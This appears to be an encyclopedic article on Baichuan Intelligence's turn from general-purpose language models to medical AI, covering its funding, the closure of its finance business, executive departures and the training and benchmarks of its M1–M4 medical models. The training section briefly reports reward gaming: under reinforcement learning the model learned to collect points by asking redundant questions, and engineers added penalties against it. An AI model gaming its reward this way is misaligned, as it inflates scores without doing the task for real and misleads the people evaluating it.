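# Baichuan Intelligence's turn from general AI models to medical AI

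## From general-purpose models to medicine, 2023 to 2024

Baichuan Intelligence (百川智能, from a phrase meaning "a hundred rivers") is a Beijing company that makes large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Wang Xiaochuan founded it in April 2023, and its early models were general-purpose. *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Wang narrowed the business to medicine in an open letter on the company's second anniversary, after the rival start-up DeepSeek had shaken the industry with a cheap and capable model. The change had begun inside the company well before that letter, but its start is hard to date, partly because much of the inside story comes from former and unnamed employees, and partly because Wang says medicine was the aim from the beginning.

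### Wang Xiaochuan and the "Chinese OpenAI"

Wang, a Chengdu native, won a gold medal at the 1996 International Olympiad in Informatics and studied computer science at Tsinghua University. He made his name with Sogou, a search engine he launched in 2004 inside the internet company Sohu. Baidu already dominated Chinese search, but Sogou drew users to its search engine through its program for typing Chinese characters, which became the most popular in the country. Sogou listed in New York in 2017, and Wang resigned in October 2021 as Tencent absorbed the company.

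Wang's farewell letter is the earliest document in the story of Baichuan's turn to medicine. He wrote that he had been curious about life science for twenty years and hoped to spend the next twenty contributing to health care and public health. He also invested in the online consultation service Chunyu Doctor, in Xiaolu, a service for traditional Chinese medicine, and in DeepCare, which applies AI to dental images. These ventures attracted little attention in the medical world, according to TMTPost's July 2026 column *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* ("Baichuan's last co-founder leaves: how Wang Xiaochuan fell behind").

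Wang founded Baichuan within half a year of ChatGPT's release. He set it up to develop a Chinese version of OpenAI, as Jiemian News put it in *Sougou founder Wang Xiaochuan joins large model race*. Medicine was not its public purpose. On 10 April 2023 the technology site DoNews reported, in its running list of stories titled *百川智能*, that Wang expected to release "China's best large model" before the end of the year. *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), from the finance outlet 达摩财经, reports his boast at the time that Baichuan would be one step behind OpenAI in its ideals and three steps ahead in putting them to use. Former Sogou colleagues joined as co-founders, including Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer, and Hong Tao, its former chief marketing officer. Researchers also joined from Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.

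Baichuan released Baichuan-7B in June 2023. The model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and worked in Chinese and English. Anyone could download it, and Peking University and Tsinghua University began using it for research. After four months of operations, the company was testing a third model, Baichuan-53B, this one for sale to businesses. Li, in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*, reported Wang's view that the race in China was still open and had room for companies besides the big corporations. Baichuan released a second generation of open models in September, which Wang declared better than LLaMA 2, Meta's open model. Baichuan2-192K followed in October and could take in about 350,000 Chinese characters at once. Baichuan 3 (January 2024) and Baichuan 4 (May 2024) completed the general-purpose line.

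### Six tigers and the price of staying in the race

Investors funded this pace, starting with US$50 million from Baichuan's first backers. In October 2023 the company raised at least US$300 million more from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others. According to Li's *New unicorn is born*, this made it one of China's new unicorns, or start-ups worth over a billion dollars. On 25 July 2024 DoNews reported a round of 5 billion yuan (about US$690 million) at a valuation of 20 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion). Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi invested again, and TMTPost also lists AI investment funds from Beijing and Shanghai among the company's backers.

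By then the press had grouped Baichuan with Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and 01.AI as the "six AI tigers", the start-ups seen as most likely to produce a Chinese rival to OpenAI. All six faced the cost of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which it learns from trillions of words of text. In 2024 the accepted way to make a better model was to pre-train a bigger one. TMTPost's columnist cites Elon Musk's estimate that OpenAI would need 30,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for GPT-5, at over US$700 million for the chips alone. That is about 5 billion yuan, as much as Baichuan raised in its July round.

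TMTPost cited market estimates that building even a model on the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, would cost a Chinese start-up at least US$40 to 50 million. A member of the pre-training team at a large Chinese technology company described to TMTPost the fear that a start-up would spend everything it had to match GPT-4, and that OpenAI or one of the giants would then give away an equal model. Some investors also doubted that the spending would pay off. Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of the venture firm GSR Ventures, said in March 2024 that he would back none of the Chinese model companies, because they had neither uses for their models nor data of their own.

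So all six needed revenue, and the usual choice was between enterprise and consumer business. Baichuan tried both. Enterprise business, which Chinese sources call "To B", means selling models, access to them or custom systems to companies and institutions. Consumer business, or "To C", means offering products that the public uses directly.

### Finance clients, a super app and Omni

The company had research, general, enterprise and healthcare groups, but in its first plans it put other things ahead of medicine.

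Baichuan first planned to build strong models and sell them to clients in fields such as finance and education. According to DoNews, it formally entered the enterprise market with Baichuan2-192K in October 2023. In December it added Baichuan2-Turbo, which businesses could access online and connect to their own documents. A former employee told TMTPost that income from such access passed 100 million yuan in 2024, that finance was the strongest field, and that Baichuan's revenue was then far above that of Zhipu and the other model start-ups. Baichuan is a private company, and the comparison rests on this one person's word. According to the same column, the income fell far short of the cost of training.

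In 2024 Baichuan shifted its emphasis to consumers. Turing Post, in a profile written after the July funding round, described the company as pursuing "super models" and "super applications" and credited it with 12 large models. The super application was to be a single assistant that people would use for nearly everything. Baichuan released its first attempt, Baixiaoying (百小应), on 22 May 2024, together with Baichuan 4. It reportedly never had more than 5,000 users a day. That is very few for a product that a company worth 20 billion yuan was relying on, and if the figure is right, management would have known within weeks.

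The other part of the consumer plan was Omni, a multimodal model that handled images, video and sound as well as text. Baichuan had little time to find a use for it. On 8 March 2025, DoNews carried a report that the company was abandoning its enterprise business, going "all in" on medicine and training no new general-purpose models, which left Omni without an obvious successor.

In May 2026 interviews summarised by TMTPost, Wang said his biggest mistake was having Baichuan pursue general-purpose models, medicine and a commercial business at the same time, which a young company could hardly manage.

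### Dating the medical turn

Depending on which event one takes as decisive, the turn to medicine falls anywhere between 2021 and 2025.

| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Farewell letter from Sogou, with its hopes for life science and medicine | Wang |
| April 2023 | Baichuan opens as a Chinese version of OpenAI | Jiemian News |
| Mid-2024 | A strategy meeting on the company's direction | Wang, in a later letter |
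| Mid-2024 | Pre-training comes almost to a halt | Press reports |
| August 2024 | The healthcare group rises within the company | Press reports |
| 31 October 2024 | Baichuan launches a new all-in-one package for enterprise clients | DoNews |
| April 2025 | Open letter narrows the company to medicine | Bloomberg Law |

Mid-2024 is the best-supported date for Baichuan's turn to medicine. Wang attributes the change to a sense of purpose and press reports attribute it to cutting back, but both place it at that time. Several former employees told TMTPost that people inside Baichuan were already arguing in 2024 over whether to continue with general-purpose models at all. In a September interview, after OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, Wang argued that large models needed a clear setting in which to develop and earn money, and gave a medical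 adviser as his example.

The reported halt in pre-training probably applied only to Baichuan's next general-purpose model, while pre-training for medicine continued. In February 2025 the company published *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a technical report on a medical model that its engineers say they trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), instead of giving a finished general-purpose model extra medical training, as is usual. This large pre-training run may have been under way before the summer of 2024, but it is more likely that the halt did not cover medical models, which would also fit the wording of the DoNews report of March 2025.

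The meeting did not settle everything, and Baichuan was still courting business clients months later with its enterprise package of October 2024. TMTPost dates the decision to the letter of April 2025 and reports that nearly all the co-founders opposed it, and that some of them were hopeful about general-purpose models. The most defensible account is that Wang chose medicine in mid-2024, gave the healthcare group more weight that August, and imposed the choice on the rest of the company only with the closures and layoffs of 2025.

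Wang's farewell letter of 2021 is evidence that medicine was the aim all along, since he wrote it before ChatGPT existed and had nothing to excuse. 达摩财经 adds that at Baichuan's founding Wang pledged the next twenty years to life science and medicine. The wording is so close to the letter's that the outlet may have misdated the quotation by two years, or Wang may have repeated himself. Nearly everything the company told the public is evidence against the claim. DoNews lists ten headlines from April 2023 to October 2024 on models, funding, the assistant and enterprise products, and none is about medicine.

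Wang's explanation is that investors in 2023 wanted general AI, and he reportedly told LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, that money was hard to raise without a general-model story. This is believable for 2023, when Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into general AI. It fits 2024 less well, because by March of that year Zhu was asking for AI applications that could make money at once. It is also unclear what investors in the 5 billion yuan round knew about the change of direction. The round closed in July 2024, at about the time of the strategy meeting and the reported halt in pre-training. The documents support both Wang's personal interest in medicine, which went back years, and a company plan that was general until the middle of 2024, and the two are compatible.

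### "Building doctors"

Wang's case for medicine starts from China's shortage of good doctors. He wants AI to add to their number, which he calls "building doctors" (造医生), whereas most medical software makes existing doctors faster, for instance by drafting notes or reading scans. A system that could do a paediatrician's work would be worth far more than a tool that saves a paediatrician an hour a day, especially to a hospital that has no good paediatrician and would gain nothing from the tool. Zhang (2025), reporting for TMTPost's English edition, quotes Wang as calling health care the industry most representative of AI's potential to "create people", whereas in other industries it creates tools.

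The argument that AI can increase the supply of doctors depends on patients and hospitals trusting it to make some decisions on its own. If a human doctor has to check each diagnosis, the AI saves that doctor time but adds to the supply of doctors only in a loose sense.

In Wang's view, building a doctor amounts to building general intelligence, which answers the charge that Baichuan had retreated into a niche. A doctor has to draw out what a patient leaves unsaid, weigh several explanations against incomplete evidence, explain the result to a frightened person and change course when the treatment fails. A machine that did all this well would have most of the abilities that general-purpose AI labs are trying to build. In remarks on o1 that fit this view, Wang compared large language models to fast thinking, or "learning", and reinforcement learning (later training in which a model's answers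 are scored and it learns to produce answers that score higher) to slow thinking, or "reflection". He expected the two to merge. Reinforcement learning needs tasks where good answers can be told from bad ones, and medical consultations, which involve a diagnosis and an outcome, are a plausible source of them.

But if an AI doctor requires general intelligence, it should cost about as much to build as general intelligence does, and Baichuan had turned away from general-purpose models when that cost was becoming too much for start-ups. The laboratories that can still afford it would also produce a capable AI doctor without aiming to. TMTPost's columnist likewise argues that hospitals will not choose a start-up for its medical knowledge if someone else has the stronger model. Wang's argument holds up only if medical ability depends on something that general training doesn't supply, such as clinical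 data or doctors' judgements of a model's answers. Baichuan bet that it does when it decided to train Baichuan-M1 from scratch. According to the model's report, efficient and practical medical models are hard to make because medical knowledge is complex and good data is scarce.

The last step in Wang's sequence is the "life model", a model of the human body. Zhang quotes Wang describing the company's mission as "Building models for life and creating doctors for humanity". Although this mentions the life model first, Wang plans to build the doctor first. That order makes sense because language models can learn medicine from textbooks, guidelines and case notes, whereas a model of the body would presumably need measurements of many bodies over long periods, which a widely used AI doctor might help to collect. The letter of April 2025 followed the same progression, from helping doctors and researchers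 with diagnosis and treatment to advancing clinical medicine and epidemiology.

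## The closure of the finance and enterprise business in 2025

In its first large cut of 2025, Baichuan closed its enterprise group, which sold mainly to financial institutions and brought in most of the company's known revenue. Deng Jiang ran the group as a vice-president and "commercial partner". His job was to win large financial clients and have custom model systems built for them, according to *百川智能联合创始人茹立云离职创业* (2026), an account by the trade outlet 鞭牛士 of the executives who have left Baichuan. Hong Tao, the co-founder who had set up the company's sales operation, also looked for large accounts until he left in December 2024.

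### What the enterprise group sold

The group was still launching products a few months before it closed. It followed the enterprise package of October 2024 with a finance model, Baichuan4-Finance, in December. *BizFinBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle real financial work, describes the model's performance as exceptional in fields such as banking, insurance, funds and securities in its survey of earlier finance models. The survey also lists a rival, XuanYuan3-70B, whose developers further trained Meta's open LLaMA 3 model on Chinese and English text. So a competitor could enter this market without paying to develop its own base model, even before DeepSeek changed the prices.

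A former employee reported sales of 100 million yuan (about US$14 million) for 2024. That was respectable for a company less than two years old, but small compared with its costs. It was roughly a third of the lowest estimate for training a GPT-4-level model, and it also had to cover running the models and serving clients.

The targets for 2025 were much higher. Press reports from before the cut mention 1 billion yuan, a figure tied to a planned stock market listing, and orders worth 1 to 2 billion yuan. If the first figure means revenue, the group had to grow about tenfold in a year. The order target is less demanding than a revenue target of the same size, because a signed order can take a long time to become revenue. 01.AI, another of the six tigers, booked 500 million yuan of orders in 2025 and 250 million yuan of audited revenue, according to figures from its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, reported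 by 达摩财经. At that ratio, Baichuan would have needed 2 billion yuan of orders, the top of its range, to bring in 1 billion yuan of revenue.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the price of a model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download it, change it and use it commercially for free. R1 lowered the price of the two main things that an enterprise business like Baichuan's sold.

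One product was access to Baichuan's models. A client sends text to the supplier's servers, receives an answer and pays by the amount of text. Switching supplier is fairly easy, since it often means little more than connecting to another server and testing the results again. Once a strong model is free to download, every cloud company can offer it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the machines. Baichuan also had to recover the cost of training, but it had little room to do so because Chinese suppliers were already charging low prices in 2024, as TMTPost notes.

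The other was private installation, which matters most in finance. Banks and insurers are reluctant to send customers' records to an outside server, so the supplier installs the model on the client's own machines and charges for the licence, the installation and adapting the model to the client's work. R1's licence was free. The full model was very large and still took expensive servers and skilled engineers to run, but a hardware seller or an ordinary IT contractor could provide those. That left model companies with custom work, which takes many people and gives little advantage to a company that owns a model.

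Baichuan4-Finance was the natural defence against free models, since a bank might pay for a model that knows Chinese financial rules and products better. That advantage lasts only while the specialised training makes up for the model's weaker general ability. A new general model can erase the advantage overnight, and the specialised model's developer then has to pay for more training to regain it.

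Bloomberg Law treats DeepSeek as the main cause of Baichuan's change of course and reports that some executives expected a shake-up or consolidation across the industry. But DeepSeek's R1 model cannot explain Wang's choice of medicine in mid-2024 or Hong's departure the month before R1 came out. It can explain the closure's timing and abruptness, since the closure came within six weeks of R1's release and only about two months after the release of the finance model.

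Enterprise business was still possible after R1. 01.AI faced the same shock, and in 2025 it gave up competing in large models to build AI applications for businesses. By May 2026 its orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan, again according to Lee. Free models lower an application maker's costs, but they competed directly with the models Baichuan was selling. Baichuan could have tried the same switch in finance, where it already had clients. The fact that it didn't is better evidence of Wang's preference for medicine than anything in the company's statements.

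### From the February meeting to the March denial

Press accounts of the closure begin with a company meeting on 17 February 2025. Two days later Baichuan moved its prompt engineers, who write and test the instructions that get a model to do a client's task, out of the enterprise group. Pandaily's *Baichuan AI Adjustment Disbanded Its Financial Team, Focusing on AI Healthcare* reports that they joined the product and research group, which oversaw the algorithm teams and the consumer products. The enterprise group could hardly deliver custom systems without them, so management had probably already decided on the closure and was keeping the staff it wanted.

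On 3 March Baichuan dissolved the rest of the group, about 40 people according to press reports, and the employees signed their termination agreements the same day. TechNode's English summary attributes the news to the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Baichuan did not dispute it. The company told the press that it was adjusting its finance business "in accordance with its established plans" to concentrate on its core business and speed up its medical work, and it pointed to the AI paediatrician it had developed with Beijing Children's Hospital. The phrase "established plans" is hard to reconcile with a finance model released in December and a sales target in the billions. It makes more sense if the plan was Wang's own from the previous summer, which the enterprise group had not been following.

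After the 8 March report that Baichuan was giving up all enterprise business, further reports in mid-March said the company had stopped training base models (the pre-trained models on which finished products are built) and would also cut its medical enterprise sales. Baichuan denied the reports. More than a year has passed, so each claim can now be checked against later events.

The report about base models was right about general-purpose models. Chen Weipeng, the co-founder who led the training of Baichuan's general base models, left that same month. Baichuan 4 is still the company's last general-purpose model, and both TMTPost and 达摩财经 write that Wang gave up investing in such models. If the report meant that Baichuan had stopped developing all models, it was wrong, because the company has since released several medical ones. The denial may therefore have been narrowly accurate, but it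 would still have misled a client who wanted to know whether a successor to Baichuan 4 was coming.

The record on medical sales is mixed. Li Shizheng, the vice-president responsible for medical models and for business with hospitals and drug companies, also left in March 2025, and 鞭牛士 connects the departures of Li and Deng with cuts and reorganisation in the medical and finance divisions. That makes some reduction in medical sales likely, but Baichuan did not give up hospitals as customers. In interviews summarised by 达摩财经, Wang named three possible sources of income: patients, drug companies and hospitals. Hospitals would pay for a package of services that brings in patients, gets them back for follow-up visits and helps them keep to their treatment. Baichuan gives institutions that serve medical workers free access to M3 Plus, one of its later medical models, according to TMTPost, whereas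 in 2024 it would have tried to charge for such access.

The claim that Baichuan was leaving enterprise business for good came into doubt about sixteen months later, when ITBear's *百川智能内测Nia Teams* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the company was testing an office product for teams. TMTPost describes the product, which is not medical, as a platform on which people and AI work together. It is still only a test, and the reports do not identify who would pay for it, but employers are the obvious buyers of office software. If Baichuan does sell it to them, it will return to the kind of business it closed and have a second line of business besides medicine.

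### Wang's letter of April 2025

Wang gave his own account in the open letter to all staff of 10 April 2025. He acknowledged in self-criticism that Baichuan had pursued too many things at once and tried to make money too early. He also wrote that management had decided to focus on medicine in 2024 but had not passed this focus on to the teams.

Wang's complaint about too many fronts is easy to accept, and he was still making it in interviews in May 2026. His complaint about making money too early is more debatable. Former employees remember the enterprise income as a strength, and one told TMTPost that it gave people inside the company a great deal of confidence. Wang's point makes sense because every custom system for a bank took engineers away from the models. But "too early" was also a convenient explanation for a company about to close its main source of revenue in favour of AI doctors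 that had not yet earned any. The criticism in the letter gives no indication of when the right time would be.

The second self-criticism is more revealing, because it confirms that the decision to focus on medicine dates from 2024 and admits that much of the company carried on as if nobody had made it. This could help explain why an enterprise package and a finance model appeared in the months after the strategy meeting, but it is hard to believe that the decision was simply "not passed on". A chief executive would know if the company were launching its main enterprise offering or training a model for one industry, and TMTPost reports that Wang had a veto over company decisions. So either Wang let the enterprise plan continue as a fallback in case medicine was slow to make money, or the co-founders understood the new direction and disagreed with it. TMTPost's account of the co-founders'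 opposition points to the second explanation, though both may be true.

Both criticisms place the trouble inside the company and before 2025, and neither concerns DeepSeek. This account fits the dates, but it is also more flattering to a founder, because it presents the closure as a correction that was months overdue. The Bloomberg Law report describes a company trying to survive, and so includes the outside pressure that the criticisms leave out.

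After the reorganisation, the letter's plan for medicine became three areas of work: the medical model, the AI doctor products built on it, and systems for hospitals. These are more closely related than the old groups were. Patients and hospitals can use the same model, and Baichuan can learn from their use where it fails, whereas it learned little from building a bank's custom system that it could use in a clinic. Wang had cut the industries Baichuan served to one, but had reduced the kinds of customer much less. Three areas are still a lot for a small company, and systems for hospitals are enterprise business by any ordinary definition, with long sales cycles and much custom work.

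### The company that remained

In the same month Baichuan shrank to no more than 300 people, according to TMTPost, and removed layers of management until only a dozen or so people reported to Wang. The 40 people from the enterprise group were few compared with those who stayed, but they had brought in the contracts.

The contributor lists in the medical models' technical reports suggest that the core research team has become small, with a stable membership and little recruitment. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 contributors and marks four as having left the team by the time it was published in September 2025. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published five months later, lists 14, one of whom had left. All 14 had already worked on M2. These lists do not necessarily include all research staff, and people missing from the second may have moved to other projects.

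All five co-founders listed by 鞭牛士 left between December 2024 and July 2026, and two vice-presidents left with the closures of March 2025.

| Left | Person | Work at Baichuan |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Hong Tao, co-founder | Sales and large clients |
| March 2025 | Jiao Ke, co-founder | Consumer products |
| March 2025 | Chen Weipeng, co-founder | Training of general base models |
| March 2025 | Deng Jiang, vice-president | Finance clients and custom finance systems |
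| March 2025 | Li Shizheng, vice-president | Medical models, hospital and drug-company clients |
| July 2025 | Xie Jian, co-founder | Multi-turn dialogue, reinforcement learning |
| July 2026 | Ru Liyun, co-founder | Co-president |

Most of these departures follow from the cuts. Once Baichuan had stopped training general models and selling to banks, Chen and Deng had little left to run. 达摩财经 reports that Chen and Jiao both went on to start AI companies. The cuts do not explain Xie's departure, because the turn to medicine had made Xie's field, reinforcement learning, more important to the company. An AI doctor has to question a patient over many turns, and Baichuan hoped to use reinforcement learning to teach it to do so well. Xie, the co-founder responsible for that work, left about two months before Baichuan published M2.

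Ru stayed for more than a year after the letter, and reports differ slightly on Ru's next move. 鞭牛士 reported on 16 July 2026 that Ru would start a business around large language models and "world models", which are meant to predict how an environment will change. The next day, 中金在线's *慧辰股份双线发力AI赛道* (2026) reported that Ru had joined the Shanghai-listed company 慧辰股份 as president in charge of new business in AI applications and computing power. The second report is more specific, and later coverage follows it.

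鞭牛士 observed that after Ru left, none of the executives who had come with Wang from Sogou remained. 达摩财经 argues that Baichuan needs to build a new management team, as 01.AI did. 01.AI also lost four co-founders around its own change of direction, but had a new management team of three in place by October 2025. AI普瑞斯's *王小川引入新合伙人* (2026) reported a first step on 1 September 2026, citing unnamed people in the industry who said that Dong Lu had joined as a partner responsible for marketing and fundraising. Dong, who had earlier worked as a journalist for about ten years, ran Sogou's marketing and served as special assistant to its chief executive from 2012 to 2019, then spent seven years as a vice-president of the car-trading platform 大搜车, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. The appointment strengthens Baichuan's ability to explain itself to the public and to investors, but it does not replace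 Chen or Xie, and the company has yet to name a new technical partner.

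## The AI doctors Baichuan has built: models, hospital trials and a consumer app

Baichuan published four generations of medical models between February 2025 and June 2026, each with a technical report by its engineers. The reports describe in detail how the company trains a model to question a patient, and they contain most of its test results. There is much less evidence of how its AI doctors perform with real patients, and it comes mainly from the press.

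### From M1 to M4

Baichuan pre-trained M1 in three stages. The first 12 trillion tokens were mostly easier, general text. The next 6 trillion were harder and more medical, and the last 2 trillion were the most complex, chosen to resemble the model's later work. According to *Baichuan-M1*, medical experts gathered over a trillion tokens from more than 200 sources, including textbooks, guidelines and real cases. Patient notes usually record what a doctor decided but not why, so the engineers had a language model identify each decision and its evidence, then write reasoning that could connect them. M1 learned from this reconstructed reasoning, which may differ from the doctors' own.

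Anyone could download the 14-billion-parameter version of M1. It averaged 72.2 on the engineers' set of medical tests, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (70.5), which is five times its size, but behind OpenAI's GPT-4o (75.0).

Six months later Baichuan gave up training from scratch. Dou and colleagues built M2 in the usual way, by giving extra medical training to Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model from Alibaba. The step-by-step reasoning in M2's training examples came mainly from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had undercut Baichuan's enterprise business. Baichuan says M3 is also based on an Alibaba model, Qwen3. The March 2025 press reports that Baichuan had stopped training base models therefore appear correct for M2 and M3. Baichuan got its best results after abandoning M1's approach, which weakens the case for that approach.

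| Model | Released | Starting point | Main change | HealthBench | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Early 2025 | From scratch | Medical text from the first stage of training | – | – |
| M2 | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Practice on simulated patients; runs on one graphics card | 60.1 | 8.4% |
| M3 | January 2026 | Qwen3 | Better questioning, fact-checking during training | 65.1 | 3.5% |
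| M4 | 2026 | Not named | Patient memory, literature search, images | 68.6 | 3.3% |

M2's main attraction was its small size. After compression, it runs on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so a hospital can easily install it on its own premises. In its model card, Baichuan reports that M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench, compared with 57.6 for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's much larger open model. M3 has 235 billion parameters and needs far more hardware.

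Anyone can download M3 and use it commercially, but Baichuan keeps M4 closed and sells access to it. *Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with tools for searching more than 40 million biomedical records, reading laboratory reports and chest X-rays, and keeping a long-term file on each patient. A fact such as a severe allergy enters that file only after it passes a confidence check and, where necessary, the user confirms it. On a test of memory in long consultations, M4 scored 86.9, against 65.8 for M3 and 81.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

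M4's results on skin disease are less encouraging. Given 4,893 photographs and no patient history, it ranked the exact diagnosis first in 31% of cases. That was the best result among the four models compared, but in about two out of five cases, none of M4's six suggestions was even in the right category of disease.

The M4 report lists 24 contributors, up from 14 for M3. Eight of the 24 had worked on neither M2 nor M3. By mid-2026 the medical research team was evidently growing again after the cuts.

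### Training a model to question a patient

General chat models tend to answer immediately, using only what the user has typed. A doctor asks questions first, because the same symptom can have a harmless or a dangerous cause. Baichuan showcases a gout case in which its model asks questions for ten rounds and then refers the patient to a doctor. Because the company chose this example, it shows what the model is meant to do but not how often it succeeds.

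Gout is a useful example for understanding the training. It causes a red, swollen and very painful joint, but so does a joint infection, which is an emergency. Several common gout drugs are risky for people with kidney disease. A good consultation therefore has to cover fever and kidney trouble, which a patient with a sore toe may not think to mention.

The training starts with doctors' judgements of what makes a good consultation. For M2, medical experts chose the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions and empathy. A language model drafted criteria for each case, and clinicians selected the best and gave each a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things a doctor should not do. Doctors could not do this for every training conversation, so Dou and colleagues used their choices to train another model to write criteria. In a check on 100 cases,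 its criteria agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time, though two criteria counted as agreeing if they concerned the same quality, even if they set different standards.

The model then practises on simulated patients, each played by a second language model from a script drawn from a medical record. M2's simulated patients had personalities and social backgrounds, so a patient short of money might resist an expensive treatment. A separate check kept them from contradicting the record or revealing too much. When Dou and colleagues built M3, they found that assertive patients made conversations unstable and hard to reproduce, so they switched to passive ones who mostly wait for questions. In a quarter of the practice conversations, the patient also interrupts with a question, often an anxious one. The change made training steadier but the practice less like a real clinic, where patients ramble,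 forget things and change the subject.

After a conversation, a language model decides which criteria it met, and a formula turns the decisions into a reward between 0 and 1. If w is a criterion's weight, and a is 1 when the conversation meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is:

(sum of w × a − sum of the negative weights) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

Suppose a simplified gout case had three criteria: asking about fever (8), asking about kidney disease (5) and recommending a drug without information about the patient's kidneys (−7). A model that asks about fever but not kidney disease, and recommends no drug, gets a reward of (8 + 7) ÷ 20, or 0.75. If it also recommends a drug, the reward falls to 0.4.

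Reinforcement learning raises this number over many conversations. The model attempts the same consultation several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Used alone, this method taught the model to collect points by asking redundant questions. When the engineers deducted points from the whole conversation for repetition, the model repeated itself less, but its questions no longer followed logically from one another.

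Their solution for M3, called SPAR, penalises individual exchanges. Suppose a gout consultation scores 0.8 and the average attempt scores 0.7. A sensible question in that consultation counts as 0.8, which is above average, so the model becomes more likely to ask such questions. If the model asks about fever a second time, the score for that exchange is multiplied by about 0.1, giving 0.08, so the model becomes much less likely to repeat the question. The good questions around it still count as 0.8. For a stiffly worded question, the multiplier is about 0.9, which makes little difference until the attempts become similar in quality.

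Baichuan trained M3 on the four stages of a consultation in turn: questioning, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the final diagnosis. A conversation moved to the next stage of training only if it passed a quality check, so M3 was not trained to diagnose from badly taken histories. M4's training adds a reward for shorter consultations, but only when their medical quality is high enough. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward by skipping important questions, such as the one about kidneys.

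Wang has claimed that every two points of questioning skill yield one point of diagnostic accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to give one diagnosing model both good and bad patient histories and measure how its accuracy changed, which the M3 report does not do. Comparing different models is not enough, because a stronger model will probably both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators* (2025), an earlier paper involving Baichuan researchers that Dou and colleagues cite, found that the weaker of the two skills limits the result. If so, no fixed ratio can hold, because better questions do little for a model that misreads the answers. Wang is probably right that questioning matters, but the two-to-one ratio is at most a rule of thumb.

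### What the scores can support

HealthBench, the OpenAI test Baichuan relies on most, consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 doctors. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a language model grades it. A high score is good evidence that a model gives full, sensible replies that doctors would approve of. Because the model writes only one reply per conversation, the test doesn't show whether it can manage a whole consultation. It also doesn't show whether patients who follow the model's advice get better.

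The test also resembles Baichuan's training, which uses the same kind of weighted criteria and a language model as judge. It may penalize false statements too little. M3 scored 66.2 before the engineers trained it to avoid factual errors and 65.1 afterwards, although the share of its claims that were false had fallen by nearly half.

On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, M2 scored 34.7 and M3 scored 44.4, an increase of 9.7 points, or 28%. Baichuan's page for M3 on Ollama, a site for downloading models, wrongly gives the increase as 28 percentage points. Dou and colleagues call M3's result the best yet, ahead of GPT-5.2's 42.0, but their earlier report on M2 gave the older GPT-5 a higher score, 46.2. They may have run the test differently for the two reports.

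M4 reportedly scored 68.6 on the full test. On the hard set it led GPT-5.5, the runner-up, by 15.9 points, a far more convincing margin than M3's. The comparison dates from June 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so a hospital choosing a model now can't use it to determine which one is ahead.

SCAN-bench, Baichuan's own test, comes closer to a doctor's work. In the version used for M3, the model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis in 303 cases. Each case has a checklist of about 29 points that the questions should cover. M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis. It beat GPT-5.2 by 12.4 points in questioning, and a group of experienced hospital doctors by more than 20. It scored 75.8 for recognising danger signs, compared with 40.1 for the doctors.

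This does not make M3 a better doctor than they are. The checklist gives points for thoroughness, so a busy doctor who is sure of the diagnosis after eight questions and stops there loses the remaining points. Baichuan had also trained M3 on simulated patients and clinical criteria much like those in the test. The 303 cases come from 12 departments, which do not include paediatrics or oncology, two of the fields in which Baichuan works with hospitals.

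Scores on simulated cases may also overstate how well a model would do with a new patient, because whoever writes up a case usually knows how it ended. Removing the name of the disease does not remove all the clues. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), which audited such tests using records from one American hospital centre, found diagnosis markedly easier from the written case than from the structured information available when the patient arrived. The audit did not cover SCAN-bench, and some of the extra information in the written cases may be history that a doctor could have obtained by asking.

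M4 reportedly scored 79.0 on the first version of SCAN-bench and 74.7 on the second, which covers follow-up visits. The second version tests a different skill, whether the model can follow an illness over time and respond to the effects of treatment, so the lower score does not indicate a decline.

To measure M3's hallucination rate, Dou and colleagues split its HealthBench answers into single factual claims and had a search program look for evidence on each. They counted a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half. M3 had 2.45% refuted and 2.07% uncertain claims, for a rate of 3.5%. GPT-5.2's rate was 3.8%, but a slightly smaller share of its claims were refuted (2.37%), so M3's lead comes from having fewer uncertain ones. These rates are per claim, so a long M3 answer with 40 claims would contain about one refuted claim on average.

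Baichuan's reported rates of 2.6% for M3 Plus and 3.3% for the newer M4 are probably not comparable. M3 Plus supports its answers with retrieved medical evidence, which should reduce errors. The M4 team reports its figure among the tests of static knowledge, which suggests that M4 answered without searching, as M3 did. If so, the right comparison is with M3's 3.5%, and M4 is slightly better. But the M4 report does not explain how the team measured the rate, and a gap of 0.2 points is too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

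Baichuan also had medical experts compare M2 with gpt-oss-120b on 57 complex cases from leading Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, its diagnosis in 43% and its handling of safety in 34%. M2 was ahead in all three areas, with its largest lead in communication and its smallest in safety.

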